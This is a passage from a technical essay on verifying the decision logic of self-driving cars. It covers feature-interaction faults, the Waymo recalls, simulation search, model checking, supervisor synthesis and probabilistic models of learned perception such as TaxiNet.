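4. A fast obstacle-avoidance layer braked whenever the car came too close to an obstacle or strayed too far from its path. It now slowed the car.
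5. The car had to accelerate from a low speed again, with the steering limit still in force, and the cycle repeated.

Each layer did what its designers intended. The planner's path followed the road, the steering limit protected the hardware, and braking is a reasonable response to a car that has left its path. A diagram of the software would show commands flowing down from the planner to the wheels, but not that a steering limit at the bottom could trigger the braking layer.

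Wongpiromsarn and colleagues responded by working out which path shapes the controller can follow safely, so that the planner can avoid the rest. This turns a hidden dependence between the two layers into a written condition, which has to change if someone alters the steering limit.

Learned perception can also form part of such a loop. Suppose a car carries a forward lidar half a metre above the road, with a level beam. Hard braking tips the car's nose down by one degree, and the beam now hits the road about 29 metres ahead. If the perception software takes those points for an obstacle, and the supervisor brakes for anything within 30 metres, the car will keep braking. The false obstacle moves with the car, staying 29 metres ahead until the car has stopped and levelled out.

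Replaying recordings can miss this fault too, because a recording made while the car was cruising contains no dip. Engineers have to test the software in a simulator or a real car where its commands change what the sensors measure next. They can also correct for the tilt before deciding which points belong to the road, but the correction has to use the tilt at the instant the lidar fired. A measurement from a tenth of a second earlier, before the nose dipped, would leave the false obstacle in place.

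### Data of different ages

A car's software components take different amounts of time to produce their results. Suppose a camera detector takes 0.3 seconds to process an image and the lidar software takes 0.05 seconds. The newest camera result then describes the scene 0.25 seconds earlier than the newest lidar result does. If the car is travelling at 15 m/s towards a stopped van, the van appears 3.75 metres further away in the camera result.

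If the supervisor treats two reports as the same object only when they lie within 2 metres of each other, it has two unconfirmed objects instead of one confirmed van. A guard that requires confirmation by both sensors stays false, and the car doesn't brake. The fault appears only above 8 m/s, where the quarter-second gap corresponds to more than 2 metres, so every test in a car park would pass.

The standard remedy is to timestamp each measurement and use the car's own motion to adjust them all to the same instant. This works well for a stopped van, but for a moving cyclist the software also has to estimate the cyclist's motion over the missing quarter-second, and an error in that estimate becomes an error in the guard.

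Old data can be as relevant as new data. When a police officer signals a car to stop, the order remains valid until the officer changes it, even if a passing lorry hides the officer for a few seconds. A system that relies only on its latest view will lose the order when the lorry blocks that view. The hypothetical car might discard any pedestrian it hasn't seen for half a second, to clear ghost objects from its list. If it also stores the officer as a pedestrian, this rule would cancel the order to stop.

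Waymo's second recall of 19 November 2026 concerned traffic officers' hand signals. Claims Journal reports that a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, the officer was then temporarily obstructed, and a collision occurred. According to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese report on NHTSA's notice, a car with the defect may not stay stopped after first stopping for a hand signal. The recall covers software older than an update of 17 September, which Waymo finished installing on 6 November.

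These accounts fit a car that stayed still only while it could see the officer, but they don't confirm that design. Latching the order, so that it holds after the officer leaves view, would prevent the fault, but the designer would then need a rule for releasing it, since an officer who gets back into a patrol car may never wave the traffic on. Cruise's car in San Francisco also moved after it lost track of a pedestrian, even though the lack of a current detection was not evidence that the road was clear.

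### General transitions and new sub-states

A new sub-state inherits general transitions from every level above it, as the railway crossing did from "driving". If DRIVE has seven general transitions and lies inside a super-state that has five, a sub-state added to DRIVE will have twelve outgoing transitions that its author didn't draw.

The same thing happens in reverse when someone adds a general transition to an existing super-state. Suppose an engineer draws an arrow from the border of DRIVE to a new "make way" state, for ambulances approaching from behind. That single arrow applies in all eight sub-states. It does what the engineer wanted in lane keeping, but in "yielding to a pedestrian" it may send the car forward while someone is still on the crossing. The edited part of the diagram shows nothing about pedestrians, so a reviewer who looks only there won't see the conflict.

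The Waymo school-bus fault resembles this in that a general rule about priority vehicles acted while the car was supposed to stay stopped. But Waymo's rule was present before the release that triggered the behaviour, and the filing doesn't mention any new state. A general transition can therefore be harmless for years because its guard is never true in a particular sub-state, then become dangerous when a new predictor makes it true. A team that reviews inherited transitions only when it edits the diagram will miss this case.

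A script can list every transition for each sub-state, including inherited ones, and flag each new combination for approval. For the "make way" arrow, the engineer would review eight combinations. The engineer could exclude "yielding to a pedestrian" with a guard, or decide that the car should first wait for the crossing to clear. With 12 general transitions and 40 sub-states, the list has 480 entries, and reviewers may start approving them without much thought. Sorting the entries by risk helps, because a transition that can start a stationary car deserves more attention than one that lowers a speed limit, although stopping can be dangerous too.

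### Searching for interactions in simulation

Reviewing pairs of rules on paper finds only the conflicts a reviewer can imagine. A program can instead search for traffic situations in which the rules fail together. Ben Abdessalem, Panichella, Nejati and colleagues tested two versions of an industrial self-driving system this way in a simulator (*Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, 2018).

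Each version combined four functions: cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead, traffic-sign recognition, pedestrian protection and automatic emergency braking. The functions could issue conflicting commands at once. For example, cruise control might command acceleration because the car ahead has pulled away, while pedestrian protection commands braking. Integration rules determined which command reached the vehicle.

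The search program, FITEST, starts by simulating random traffic situations and scoring the results. It then keeps the most promising situations, combines and alters them, and simulates again. The score has to reward near failures, because a simple pass or fail would not guide the search. For example, a test in which the car misses a pedestrian by half a metre is a better starting point than one in which it misses by ten metres.

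Ben Abdessalem and colleagues combined three measures to guide the search, because a search guided only by distance to a failure might keep finding crashes caused by one bad function. The first measure reflects how close a test comes to exercising each branch of the integration rules, and the second how close the car comes to breaking a safety requirement. The third directs the search towards faults in how the functions are combined, by rewarding tests in which the rules replace one function's command with a less safe one, such as weaker braking.

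The search found more than twice as many feature interaction failures with the combined score as with rule coverage alone or closeness to failure alone. Experts on the system confirmed that the failures came from real faults, which they had not found by analysing the functions and their requirements. This is good evidence that a competent review can miss such faults. It doesn't show how often the failures would occur on the road, because the search looks for bad situations regardless of how likely they are.

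The method also depends on what the testers specify. To find the school-bus fault, they would have to include a bus with a stop arm, a requirement that the car stay still, and traffic that might lead the software to classify the car as being in the way. They would also have to run the actual predictor in the simulation, because if they replaced it with perfect predictions of each vehicle's motion, the software would never wrongly classify the car as blocking the bus.

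Zhong, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022) applied a similar search to a system with learned perception in *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*. They found more than 150 crashes that arise when driver-assistance software combines camera and radar data badly. A simulated crash can have many causes, so they also ran a causal analysis to check that the combination method was responsible. Without that check, a team may waste time correcting a rule that had little to do with the failure.

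### Locating a fault and repairing it

The school-bus recall provides some evidence in favour of explicit rules, although these cases could also be read as an argument against them. Waymo could state which feature had moved the car, which release had triggered it, and what should take priority. It began installing a correction 44 days after the first known event.

Waymo also described the remedy as a change in what the car prioritises, though the software contained other changes. If the hold for a school bus always outranks the rule about blocking other vehicles, a bad prediction can no longer release the car through that rule, even after the predictor is next changed. If Waymo corrected only the predictor, a later version could bring the fault back. The new priority does not protect other rules that use the same faulty prediction.

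Explicit rules can also make automatic repair possible. *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems* (Ben Abdessalem et al., 2020) describes a program that locates faulty integration rules, changes them and reruns the tests, starting with the most severe failures. It resolved the known interaction failures in two industrial systems with the same four functions in less than 16 hours. A repaired system may still have interaction failures that the tests don't cover, and an engineer still has to judge whether the new rules make sense.

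In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether Waymo's school-bus remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after Waymo finished the update. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

That doesn't prove the update had no effect, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose Waymo's cars passed one stopped bus a week in the 12 school weeks before the remedy, and the update cut the rate by 60%. Over the 35 later school weeks, they would still have passed 14 buses, more than half of the total of 26. A growing fleet would have added more. Judging the repair requires a rate per mile or per encounter with a school bus, which NHTSA's notice doesn't give. The later incidents do show that the cars were still passing stopped buses, and the remote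 assistant's wrong answer in January was one way that could happen.

In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman argues that Waymo tried quick fixes for problems with floods, school buses and construction zones, and that further incidents and a recall followed in each case. He thinks the company should have started a rapid investigation and restricted driving after the first construction-zone event on 11 April, instead of waiting until more occurred a week later. Waymo's filing doesn't show what the company did during that week.

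His criticism concerns the company's process, but it also shows a limit of explicit rules. An engineer who can find and change a rule in an afternoon may do so before anyone understands why the situation arose. A new exception also has to work with every existing rule, so adding one after a single incident to a supervisor with 40 rules creates 40 new pairs to check.

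## Exhaustive checking of the state machine

A model checker is a program that can examine every pair of rules in a supervisor, including the 40 new pairs created by adding one exception to 40 existing rules. It follows every sequence of events the supervisor could encounter and prints any sequence it finds that violates a stated requirement. It can do this without a description of how the learned components work, by treating their outputs as inputs that may take any value at any time.

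### Checking the bus stop

The engineer first writes the supervisor as a transition system: a set of states, the states it can start in, and the permitted steps between states. A state must record everything that can affect the next step, so it includes more than the active box in the state diagram.

A simplified version of the hypothetical car has three boxes: lane keeping, waiting for a bus, and DEGRADED. It also has two true-or-false inputs, "bus ahead" and "lidar silent", so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states. Each input may change independently on any tick, which gives each state four possible successors and the system 48 possible steps. Inner arrows take the car from lane keeping to waiting when a bus is ahead, and back when the bus has gone. An outer arrow takes it from either of those boxes to DEGRADED when the lidar is silent. If an inner and an outer arrow both apply, the car follows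 the inner one, as in UML.

Next, the engineer states a property in temporal logic, which adds words about time to ordinary logic. In the version called linear temporal logic, □ means "always" and ♢ means "eventually":

□(lidar silent → ♢ DEGRADED)

In words, whenever the lidar is silent, the car is in DEGRADED then or at some later time. A run that breaks this property must go on forever, because a run that stops short might still have reached DEGRADED afterwards. The checker therefore looks for a loop. It builds a small automaton that accepts only runs that break the property, runs it alongside the model, and searches the combination for a cycle that it can reach and repeat. Here it finds one:

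| Tick | State | Bus ahead | Lidar silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lane keeping | Yes | No |
| 2 | Waiting for a bus | No | Yes |
| 3 and every later tick | Lane keeping | No | No |

On tick 2, the inner transition takes priority and the fault is lost. The same failure appeared in the comparison of priority rules, but exhaustive checking finds it without anyone having to suspect it first.

If the engineer latches the fault, the checker finds a second counterexample, in which the car switches forever between lane keeping and waiting and never takes the fault arrow. Adding "no fault is present" to the guards of the inner arrows removes this loop, and the property holds. The property would also hold if the engineer instead assumed that the detector never alternates forever, but the proof would then depend on unverified behavior of a neural network.

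"Eventually" also sets no deadline, so a car that took an hour to react would satisfy the property. If the engineer adds STOPPED to the model, the checker will report a violation when a parked car's lidar fails and the car stays parked. That behavior is harmless, so the engineer should change the property to say "DEGRADED or STOPPED".

When the inputs can take any value, the result covers every output the supervisor's learned components could produce, including those of versions that nobody has trained yet. For the school-bus fault, the engineer would specify that the car must stay in the waiting state while the detector reports active bus signals. Within a few steps, the checker would find the transition that lets a car leave that state when it is blocking a priority vehicle, even if the current predictor never makes that transition's guard true at a school bus. Recorded drives would not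 reveal the fault until the predictor changed. But unrestricted inputs also produce absurd runs, such as one in which a bus appears and vanishes ten times a second, and someone has to decide which to rule out.

### When nesting saves work

A checker can flatten a nested machine and search the result, but the flat machine may have far more states than the nested one. Alur and Yannakakis, in *Model Checking of Hierarchical State Machines*, give the example of a digital clock. Its top level has 24 hour states, which all refer to the same machine of 60 minute states, and each minute state refers to the same machine of 60 second states. The nested machine has 24 + 60 + 60 = 144 states, and the flat machine has 24 × 60 × 60 = 86,400.

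Alur and Yannakakis prove that the checker can often avoid flattening. Their search goes through the minute machine once, records which of its exits can be reached, and reuses that record for the other 23 hours. Finding out whether a bad state is reachable then takes time proportional to the size of the drawing. For a property φ in linear temporal logic, the time is at most proportional to

|*K*| × 8<sup>|φ|</sup>

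where |*K*| is the size of the drawing and |φ| the length of the formula. The second factor grows fast, but most formulas are short.

Checking a nested state machine without flattening it saves work when the machine reuses routines, but the running supervisor reuses none. Its 8 + 3 + 2 = 13 sub-states each appear once, so flattening gives 13 states and some extra arrows. Nesting makes this diagram easier to read but barely reduces the checker's work. If six manoeuvres shared one ten-state routine for crossing a lane line, the checker could search 16 states instead of 60.

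Exits from a shared machine can cancel the saving from sharing it. Some useful properties concern what is possible, such as whether STOPPED can be reached from every reachable state. Whether such a property holds inside a shared machine can depend on what follows each exit, so the checker may need a separate copy of the machine for every combination of exits after which the property holds or fails. For a single temporal operator, two exits can require four copies and five exits can require 32. A generalised transition adds another exit.

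The fast method also does not allow properties that mention the context. An engineer could state a property of the lane-crossing routine in general, but not of lane crossing during a pull-over. This is awkward for a safety review because the same sub-state may be safe under one super-state and dangerous under another.

### When parallel regions bring the blow-up back

Adding variables or parallel regions makes checking much harder. *Communicating Hierarchical State Machines* (Alur, Kannan and Yannakakis, 1999) analyses how hard checking is when nesting is combined with parallel regions, and *Formal Analysis of Hierarchical State Machines* (Alur) surveys the results. *Analysis of Boolean Programs* covers nested machines with Boolean variables. The table gives the worst-case difficulty of deciding whether a machine can reach a bad state.

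| Machine | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Nested, no variables, no parallel regions | Polynomial time |
| Nested, with yes-or-no variables | PSPACE-complete |
| Nested and parallel, regions synchronise only at their top level | PSPACE-complete |
| Nested and parallel, mixed freely | EXPSPACE-complete |

Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for a PSPACE-complete problem. An EXPSPACE-complete problem is worse, because in the worst case the memory needed grows exponentially with the size of the drawing. If each machine has *k* states, *d* machines run side by side, and the nesting is *m* levels deep, the number of states can grow in proportion to

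*k*<sup>*d*<sup>*m*</sup></sup>

For two parallel machines with ten states each, this expression gives 100 combined states at one level of nesting, 10,000 at two and 100 million at three. A designer who wants a checkable supervisor should therefore put the parallel regions at the top of the diagram and avoid nesting further regions inside their states.

The supervisor in the running example follows that advice. With its sensor and radio regions, it has 13 × 4 × 3 = 156 combinations of states, which a laptop can search instantly. But latches and timers add combinations without making the diagram look bigger. A latch is a yes-or-no variable, so each latched fault can double the number, and a two-minute timer that counts tenths of a second multiplies it by 1,200, to about 187,000.

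### Checking guards without a search

Some faults can be found without exploring the machine's states. In 1996, Mats Heimdahl and Nancy Leveson published an analysis of the requirements for TCAS II, the system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The requirements were written as a hierarchical state machine in RSML, a language based on Harel's diagrams. Heimdahl and Leveson checked whether the requirements were complete, with a response to every possible input, and consistent, with no conflicting responses to the same input.

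Suppose *n* arrows leave a state with the same trigger and have guards *g*<sub>1</sub> to *g*<sub>*n*</sub>. Completeness requires that *g*<sub>1</sub> ∨ … ∨ *g*<sub>*n*</sub> is always true, so at least one arrow can fire. Consistency requires that *g*<sub>*i*</sub> ∧ *g*<sub>*j*</sub> is never true for two different arrows. If the hypothetical car pulls over after a fault when its speed is below 30 km/h and stops in lane when its speed is above 50 km/h, it has no response at 40 km/h, so the guards are incomplete. If an engineer swaps the two thresholds, both arrows can fire at 40 km/h and the guards are inconsistent.

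This method works directly on the guards and doesn't generate the reachable states, so it avoids the blow-up, but it can report a clash in a situation the machine never reaches. A later experience report, *On the analysis needs when verifying state-based software requirements*, describes another source of false reports. The original tool treated each condition as an independent true-or-false variable, so "speed below 30" and "speed above 50" could both be true at once, and the tool would report a conflict that no car could produce. After several refinements, the researchers concluded that avoiding large numbers of these reports often requires a theorem prover, which can reason about what the conditions mean.

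### A safe stop on a research vehicle

In *Design and Formal Verification of a Safe Stop Supervisor*, Krook, Svensson and colleagues (2019) checked a supervisor and then used it to drive the Research Concept Vehicle, an experimental electric car at KTH in Stockholm. The car had to drive by road from one car park to another. The supervisor coordinated a path planner for car parks, another for roads, and a third that could stop the car, preferably outside the traffic lanes. If the third planner failed, the supervisor commanded the car to brake as hard as possible.

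The design relies on a generalised transition from a super-state that encloses the driving states, so a sensor failure in any of them leads to the safe-stop state. The researchers drew the machine in Stateflow, which generated the C++ code for the car. They then rewrote the machine by hand in the input language of SPIN, a widely used model checker, and added models of the other components and of the car's motion along its path. The resulting model had six components that exchanged messages through queues.

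SPIN confirmed all seven properties in 247 seconds.

| Property | Steps explored | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The car keeps completing missions, or ends in a safe stop or an emergency stop | 127 million | 136 s |
| The car always comes to a standstill eventually | 35 million | 38 s |
| A sensor failure always leads to a safe stop or an emergency stop | 29 million | 32 s |
| Four further properties, each forbidding a bad state, such as driving past the end of a path before the next one is known | 8 million each | 10 s each |

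The last four were cheaper because one bad state is enough to break them, so SPIN did not have to look for loops.

Krook and colleagues also had SPIN check the property that the car never reaches its goal, which they wanted to be false. SPIN refuted it in 0.6 seconds. The test is valuable because a model in which the car can't move would pass many of the other checks.

One of the printed formulas appears to be weaker than its English description, which says that after a safe stop, some error must have occurred *and* the safe-stop planner must have succeeded. If "and" binds before "or" as usual, the brackets attach the second condition only to the last of four kinds of error. After a sensor failure, the formula is then true whether or not the planner succeeded. This may be only a slip in the printed version, but if the file that SPIN checked had the same slip, SPIN could have reported that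 the property held even if the planner had failed after a sensor failure.

In the road test, Krook and colleagues simulated a GPS failure while the car was driving towards its goal. The supervisor switched to the safe-stop planner, and the car stopped beside the road, as it had in simulation. This supports the claim that the model was translated correctly to the car, but only for one sequence of states. The test didn't cover failure detection, because the researchers deliberately signalled the failure to the supervisor. They leave how to recognise hazardous conditions to future research. They also acknowledge that the proof guarantees only that the supervisor activates the safe-stop planner. If the planner finds no suitable path, the car brakes hard and probably stops in a traffic lane.

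### A lane change to the wrong side

The KTH study reports no defect in the supervisor, which was designed with checking in mind. *Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2019) examines existing code at Zenuity, a Swedish developer of driving software. The code, which was still in development, managed the stages of a lane change. A planner sent it a request for a left change, a right change or no change, and it sent the direction to the path planner and the indicators.

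An earlier study had found that the car could indicate right, check the traffic on the right, and then move left. Selvaraj and colleagues wrote a stricter property, that every completed lane change must be to the side indicated, and tried to find the violation with three tools.

| Tool | What the researchers built | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supremica | A state machine with 20 variables; 1,522,117 reachable states once combined with the property | Violation found in under a second, with a trace of 43 events |
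| TLA+ | A 250-line description with 20 variables | Violation found, with a trace of 5 steps |
| SPARK | A rewrite of the code with conditions attached to each procedure | Some conditions unproved, cause unclear |

Supremica's model had only 76 locations, so most of the 1.5 million states came from the variables. Its trace has 43 steps and the TLA+ trace has five, partly because Supremica's model splits one call of the code into several events, whereas a TLA+ step can cover a whole function. An engineer looking for the cause would probably prefer the shorter trace.

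SPARK works on program code directly, so in principle it leaves less room for modelling errors. But a failed proof may mean the code is wrong or the tool needs more hints, and the researchers couldn't tell which without further manual analysis. They found SPARK better suited to faults such as division by zero, which are hard to represent in the other two.

The wrong-side fault is strong evidence for model checking, because it was a dangerous error in real industrial code and engineers could replay the counterexample. Selvaraj and colleagues consider counterexamples the benefit that best justifies the effort in an industrial setting. Their main complaint is how much effort it takes, since they had to translate the MATLAB code by hand for each tool and a company would have to keep the translation up to date alongside normal development.

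### Forty-two ways to fail

A supervisor that must handle combinations of faults can become too large to check exhaustively. In *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking*, Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner (2020) checked the logic that selects which of several redundant channels controls a vehicle. The logic had to choose correctly between a normal mode and three fallback modes after any single or double failure. The model had about 1,500 lines, 69 state variables and 42 possible failure states.

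The 42 failures can be combined in about 4.4 trillion ways. Fritzsch and colleagues instead ran the checker once for each single failure and each ordered pair, for a total of 42 + 42 × 42 = 1,806 runs. Some runs still exhausted the memory or went on for hours, so the team switched to bounded model checking, which looks only for violations within a fixed number of steps. With a limit of 70 steps, all 1,806 cases finished in about 30 hours on 40 processor cores. Triple failures, counted in the same way, would take another 51 days.

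Each step represented 10 milliseconds, so the check covered the first 0.7 seconds of operation, including 0.15 seconds of start-up. That is reasonable for logic that settles quickly after a fault, but it can't find an error that takes a full second to develop. The researchers also assumed that each failure occurs only once in a run, so the check excluded intermittent faults, such as a loose connector that fails, recovers and fails again. Such faults make supervisors chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth between states.

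Writing the model exposed gaps in the specification before the checker was run. The specification did not fully settle whether the order of two failures mattered, or whether it mattered if they overlapped. A reader can miss such gaps, but they had to be resolved to write the model in the checker's input language.

### Computing the supervisor from its requirements

Checking a hand-written machine shows where it is wrong without saying how to correct it. Supervisory control theory, which Ramadge and Wonham developed in the 1980s, turns the task round and computes the machine. The engineer supplies a model of the system to be controlled, a set of requirements, and a division of events into controllable ones, such as starting a lane change, and uncontrollable ones, such as a lidar failure. The tool then works by deletion:

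1. Combine the model and the requirements into one machine that contains every possible behaviour.
2. Delete each state that breaks a requirement.
3. Delete each state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a deleted state.
4. Delete each state from which the machine can no longer reach a desired end, such as the goal or a safe stop.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing more disappears.

The result is the most permissive supervisor that meets the requirements. It is the discrete-state counterpart of the recoverable set of physical situations.

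The method enforces requirements exactly as written. Suppose the engineer of the hypothetical car requires that it never be moving across a lane line while its lidar is lost. The lidar can fail at any moment, so step 3 deletes every state in which the car is moving across a line, and the computed supervisor never changes lanes. The engineer probably meant that the car must not *start* a lane change without its lidar, and must finish or abandon a lane change already under way when the lidar fails.

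In *Formal Synthesis of Safe Stop Tactical Planners for an Automated Vehicle*, Krook, Kianfar and Fabian (2020) used Supremica to recompute part of the KTH supervisor in this way. They also used TuLiP, a reactive synthesis tool, which looks for a strategy that meets the requirements whatever the environment does, within stated assumptions. Supremica produced a machine with 116 states and TuLiP one with 73, each in under a second.

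Both machines met their formal requirements, but both formal versions contained a mistake. The car was supposed to brake hard only when no safe-stop path was available, but the formulas allowed hard braking after any sensor failure. The researchers could see the mistake in Supremica's result because a maximally permissive machine includes every action the requirements allow. TuLiP had to select one action and happened to select the right one, so the mistake did not show in its result. TuLiP's planner also stopped the car by removing its path, as though a moving car needed no braking distance, and the researchers had to add a requirement to forbid this.

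Synthesis removes the work of writing and checking the supervisor but adds work on requirements. Some requirements are implicit in the code of a hand-written machine, but a synthesis tool ignores any that nobody states. If two requirements conflict, both tools return an empty result without identifying which two. The computed planners also used a less detailed model of the car. The model for SPIN had included speed and position, but the planners distinguished only "stopped" from "driving", because paths of varying length would have produced too many states.

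### Learning a model from the code

Another approach keeps the hand-written supervisor and automates its translation into a formal model. Selvaraj (2022), in *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods*, did this for the Zenuity lane-change code with automata learning, which involves no neural network. One of the two algorithms used, L*, sends sequences of inputs to the program, records the outputs, and constructs a candidate state machine that matches them. It then compares the candidate with the program on further sequences and adds states wherever the two differ.

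This removes the most tedious step in the Zenuity study, and engineers can repeat it after each change to the code. However, the learned model is only as good as the comparison. With three possible requests per call, there are 243 sequences of five calls but about 3.5 billion sequences of 20. The model may lack a state that the program enters only after a long and unusual sequence, in which case a model checker can't find faults in that state.

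| Method | What engineers no longer write | What they still write |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Individual test cases for the properties checked | The supervisor, a formal copy of it, a model of its surroundings, the properties |
| Synthesis | The supervisor | A model of its surroundings, a complete set of requirements |
| Learning from code | The formal copy | The supervisor, the choice of inputs and outputs to observe, a model of its surroundings, the properties |

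### What a proof leaves open

Road testing is a poor substitute for these proofs. According to *Formal Methods and Safety for Automated Vehicles* (Krook, 2022), establishing the safety of a decision-making planner by driving alone would take 255 million miles without an accident, and a software change could mean starting again. A four-minute SPIN run is far quicker, but it proves something narrower than the planner's overall safety.

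A proof from exhaustive checking applies directly to the formal model of the supervisor. If the team edits the supervisor without updating the model, the proof no longer applies to the supervisor. The model must also follow the same execution rules as the car's software. For example, a proof that relies on outer transitions taking priority over inner ones does not hold for code that Rhapsody generates from the same diagram. Krook and colleagues limited this risk at KTH by using only a small, simple subset of Stateflow.

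Assumptions about the surroundings can do more damage, because a wrong one may make a property easier to prove. The KTH proof assumes that emergency braking can always stop the car, so it does not cover brake failure. Selvaraj's thesis deals with subtle modelling errors that let a faulty design pass as safe. In the running example, an engineer might assume that the lidar never fails during a lane change. Every property about lidar faults during lane changes would then hold, since the model contains no such faults. The engineer could detect this with a check like the one with the unreachable goal, using the tool to try to prove that a lidar fault never happens during a lane change. A successful proof would show that the model wrongly excludes these faults.

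People write the properties to be checked, and Krook's thesis identifies the difficulty of foreseeing how several desired properties interact as an obstacle to using these methods. This is the feature-interaction problem again, among requirements instead of rules. A model checker can examine all 40 new pairs of rules, but only against the properties it is given. If nobody wrote that the car must stay still after hitting a person, the checker will not flag a supervisor that makes the car pull over.

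Even a well-chosen property usually refers to events inside the software, such as "pedestrian ahead", so a car can satisfy the property and still hit a pedestrian its detector missed.

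## Bringing the learned component into the proof

A proof can account for the pedestrian the detector missed only if it includes the detector, but an exact description is infeasible for most networks. A colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels, for example, can take 256<sup>1,800,000</sup> different values (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018, *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*). Engineers therefore replace the learned component in the proof with something simpler, in one of four main ways.

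| What stands in for the learned part | What engineers prove | What they measure | What they assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| A table of error rates | The probability of failure in a model | How often the network gives each answer | Errors depend only on the current situation, and the test data match real use |
| A condition on its outputs | The system is safe while the outputs meet the condition | How often they violate it | The motion model is right, and the system can stop safely after a violation |
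| Any command within fixed limits | No such command can make the vehicle break its safety limit | Braking strength and delays | Perception supplies the right safety limit |
| Evidence for each decision | Evidence that passes the check shows the action to be safe | How often the learned part can supply it | The sensor readings are genuine and accurate |

### A table of errors for TaxiNet

Boeing has been developing an experimental system that steers aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading from a camera image. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, calculated the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

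They divided position into five bands and heading into three, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images, and counted its answers. The results for heading were:

| True heading | Estimate: straight | Estimate: left | Estimate: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

This table and a similar one for position replace both the camera and the network. The rest of the model is a controller *g*, which turns an estimate *y* into a command, and a motion rule *f*, which turns a situation and a command into the next situation. The probability of moving from situation *s* to situation *s*′ in one step is

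*P*(*s*, *s*′) = Σ α(*s*, *y*), summed over every estimate *y* for which *f*(*s*, *g*(*y*)) = *s*′

where α(*s*, *y*) is the measured probability of estimate *y* in situation *s*. A model like this, in which the next state depends only on the present one and on chance, is called a Markov chain. A probabilistic model checker can calculate how likely it is to reach a bad state. The tables stay the same size however many parameters the network has.

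The published figures allow a calculation of the first two steps by hand. The aircraft starts on the line, pointing straight along it.

1. TaxiNet estimates the position as central with probability 0.842 and the heading as left with probability 0.304. The controller responds to that pair of estimates by turning right. The pair has probability 0.256, and other errors that also cause a right turn raise the total to 0.266. The aircraft is now right of the line and pointing right.
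2. Another right turn would take the aircraft past 35 degrees. The controller makes that turn if TaxiNet estimates the position as central (0.339) and the heading as left (0.107). Together with rarer errors, this has probability 0.037.

The probability of failing this way is 0.266 × 0.037, or just under 1%. A mistaken left turn at the start adds only about five in a million, because TaxiNet is much better at recognising that the aircraft is pointing left.

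Suppose that retraining changes only the bottom row of the heading table, from 37.7%, 10.7% and 51.6% to 10%, 30% and 60%. Heading accuracy over all the images rises from 70.0% to 71.5%, so a team that compared only accuracy would choose the new network, but the probability of failure within two steps nearly triples, to 2.7%. The new network makes fewer mistakes when the aircraft points right, but more of the kind that makes the controller turn the wrong way.

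Păsăreanu and colleagues wrote a simple controller and motion rule for the study, so these percentages don't describe a Boeing product. They also modeled errors in position and heading as independent, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

The tables are only estimates. TaxiNet never mistook left for right in 2,101 images, but this shows only that the true rate is below about 0.14%, with 95% confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a second tool to calculate confidence intervals for the probability of failure. The model checker analysed 30 steps in under a tenth of a second, but the second tool could not get beyond four steps in two hours. Even to reach four steps, the researchers had to leave out every error that never occurred in the data, although this made very little difference in a shorter test.

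They also tried a run-time check that rejects an image if the network's internal activity resembles its activity on images it had got wrong. About 82% of images passed, and heading accuracy on those was 76%. With the tables for these images, the probability of failure within two steps falls from 0.98% to 0.43%. After a rejection, the system takes another picture, and it aborts after ten consecutive rejections. If rejections were independent, this would happen about once in 30 million attempts. However, when low sun shines into the camera, later pictures are likely to be rejected for the same reason as the first.

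### Choosing a controller to suit the errors

Engineers can also use measured error rates to design the supervisor. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents DeepDECS, a method that computes controllers for a network with known weaknesses. In one test, a simulated robot travels between waypoints and may meet another moving machine. A network predicts whether the robot is on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to go or wait.

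DeepDECS also uses quick checks on each prediction. One of them requires the network's confidence, after calibration, to be at least 0.8. In 49,000 test cases, the network recognised a clear path 95% of the time when its prediction passed this check and 50% of the time when it didn't. The model assumes that the robot is on a collision course in a quarter of encounters. With that assumption, the published counts give four levels of risk:

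| Prediction | Confidence check | Probability of a collision course |
|---|---|---|
| Collision course | Passed | 82% |
| Collision course | Failed | 46% |
| Clear | Failed | 10% |
| Clear | Passed | 2% |

Without the check, the controller could distinguish only two levels, 57% and 4%. With it, the controller can wait at 46% and go at 10%, or act cautiously at both if a collision would be serious.

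DeepDECS searches for the best probability of waiting at each level. With four levels and probabilities in steps of 0.1, there are 11<sup>4</sup> = 14,641 candidate controllers. A model checker calculates each one's collision risk and journey time. DeepDECS discards any with less than a 90% chance of a collision-free journey, then keeps those that no other candidate beats on both measures. A 10% collision risk is acceptable here only because the researchers assume that collisions do little damage.

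Calinescu and colleagues compared DeepDECS with a method that treats the network's outputs as correct. That method's predictions differed considerably from the outcomes its controllers achieved. In a second test, on alerting inattentive drivers, it predicted that none of its best controllers would meet the requirements, while DeepDECS found controllers that did, according to its model. Both tests used simulated systems, although the driver data came from people in a driving simulator.

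The paper proves two theorems that are useful to a designer. The first is that if no controller could meet the requirements with perfect perception, none can meet them with the network, so a team can find out early that better perception won't be enough. The second is that adding another check never makes the best available controller worse, since a controller can always ignore the result. In the tests, a second check helped much less than the first, and running both took up to 110 milliseconds per prediction. Both theorems apply to the model, so neither guarantees anything about a robot whose error rates differ from the measured ones.

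### Errors that outlast one picture

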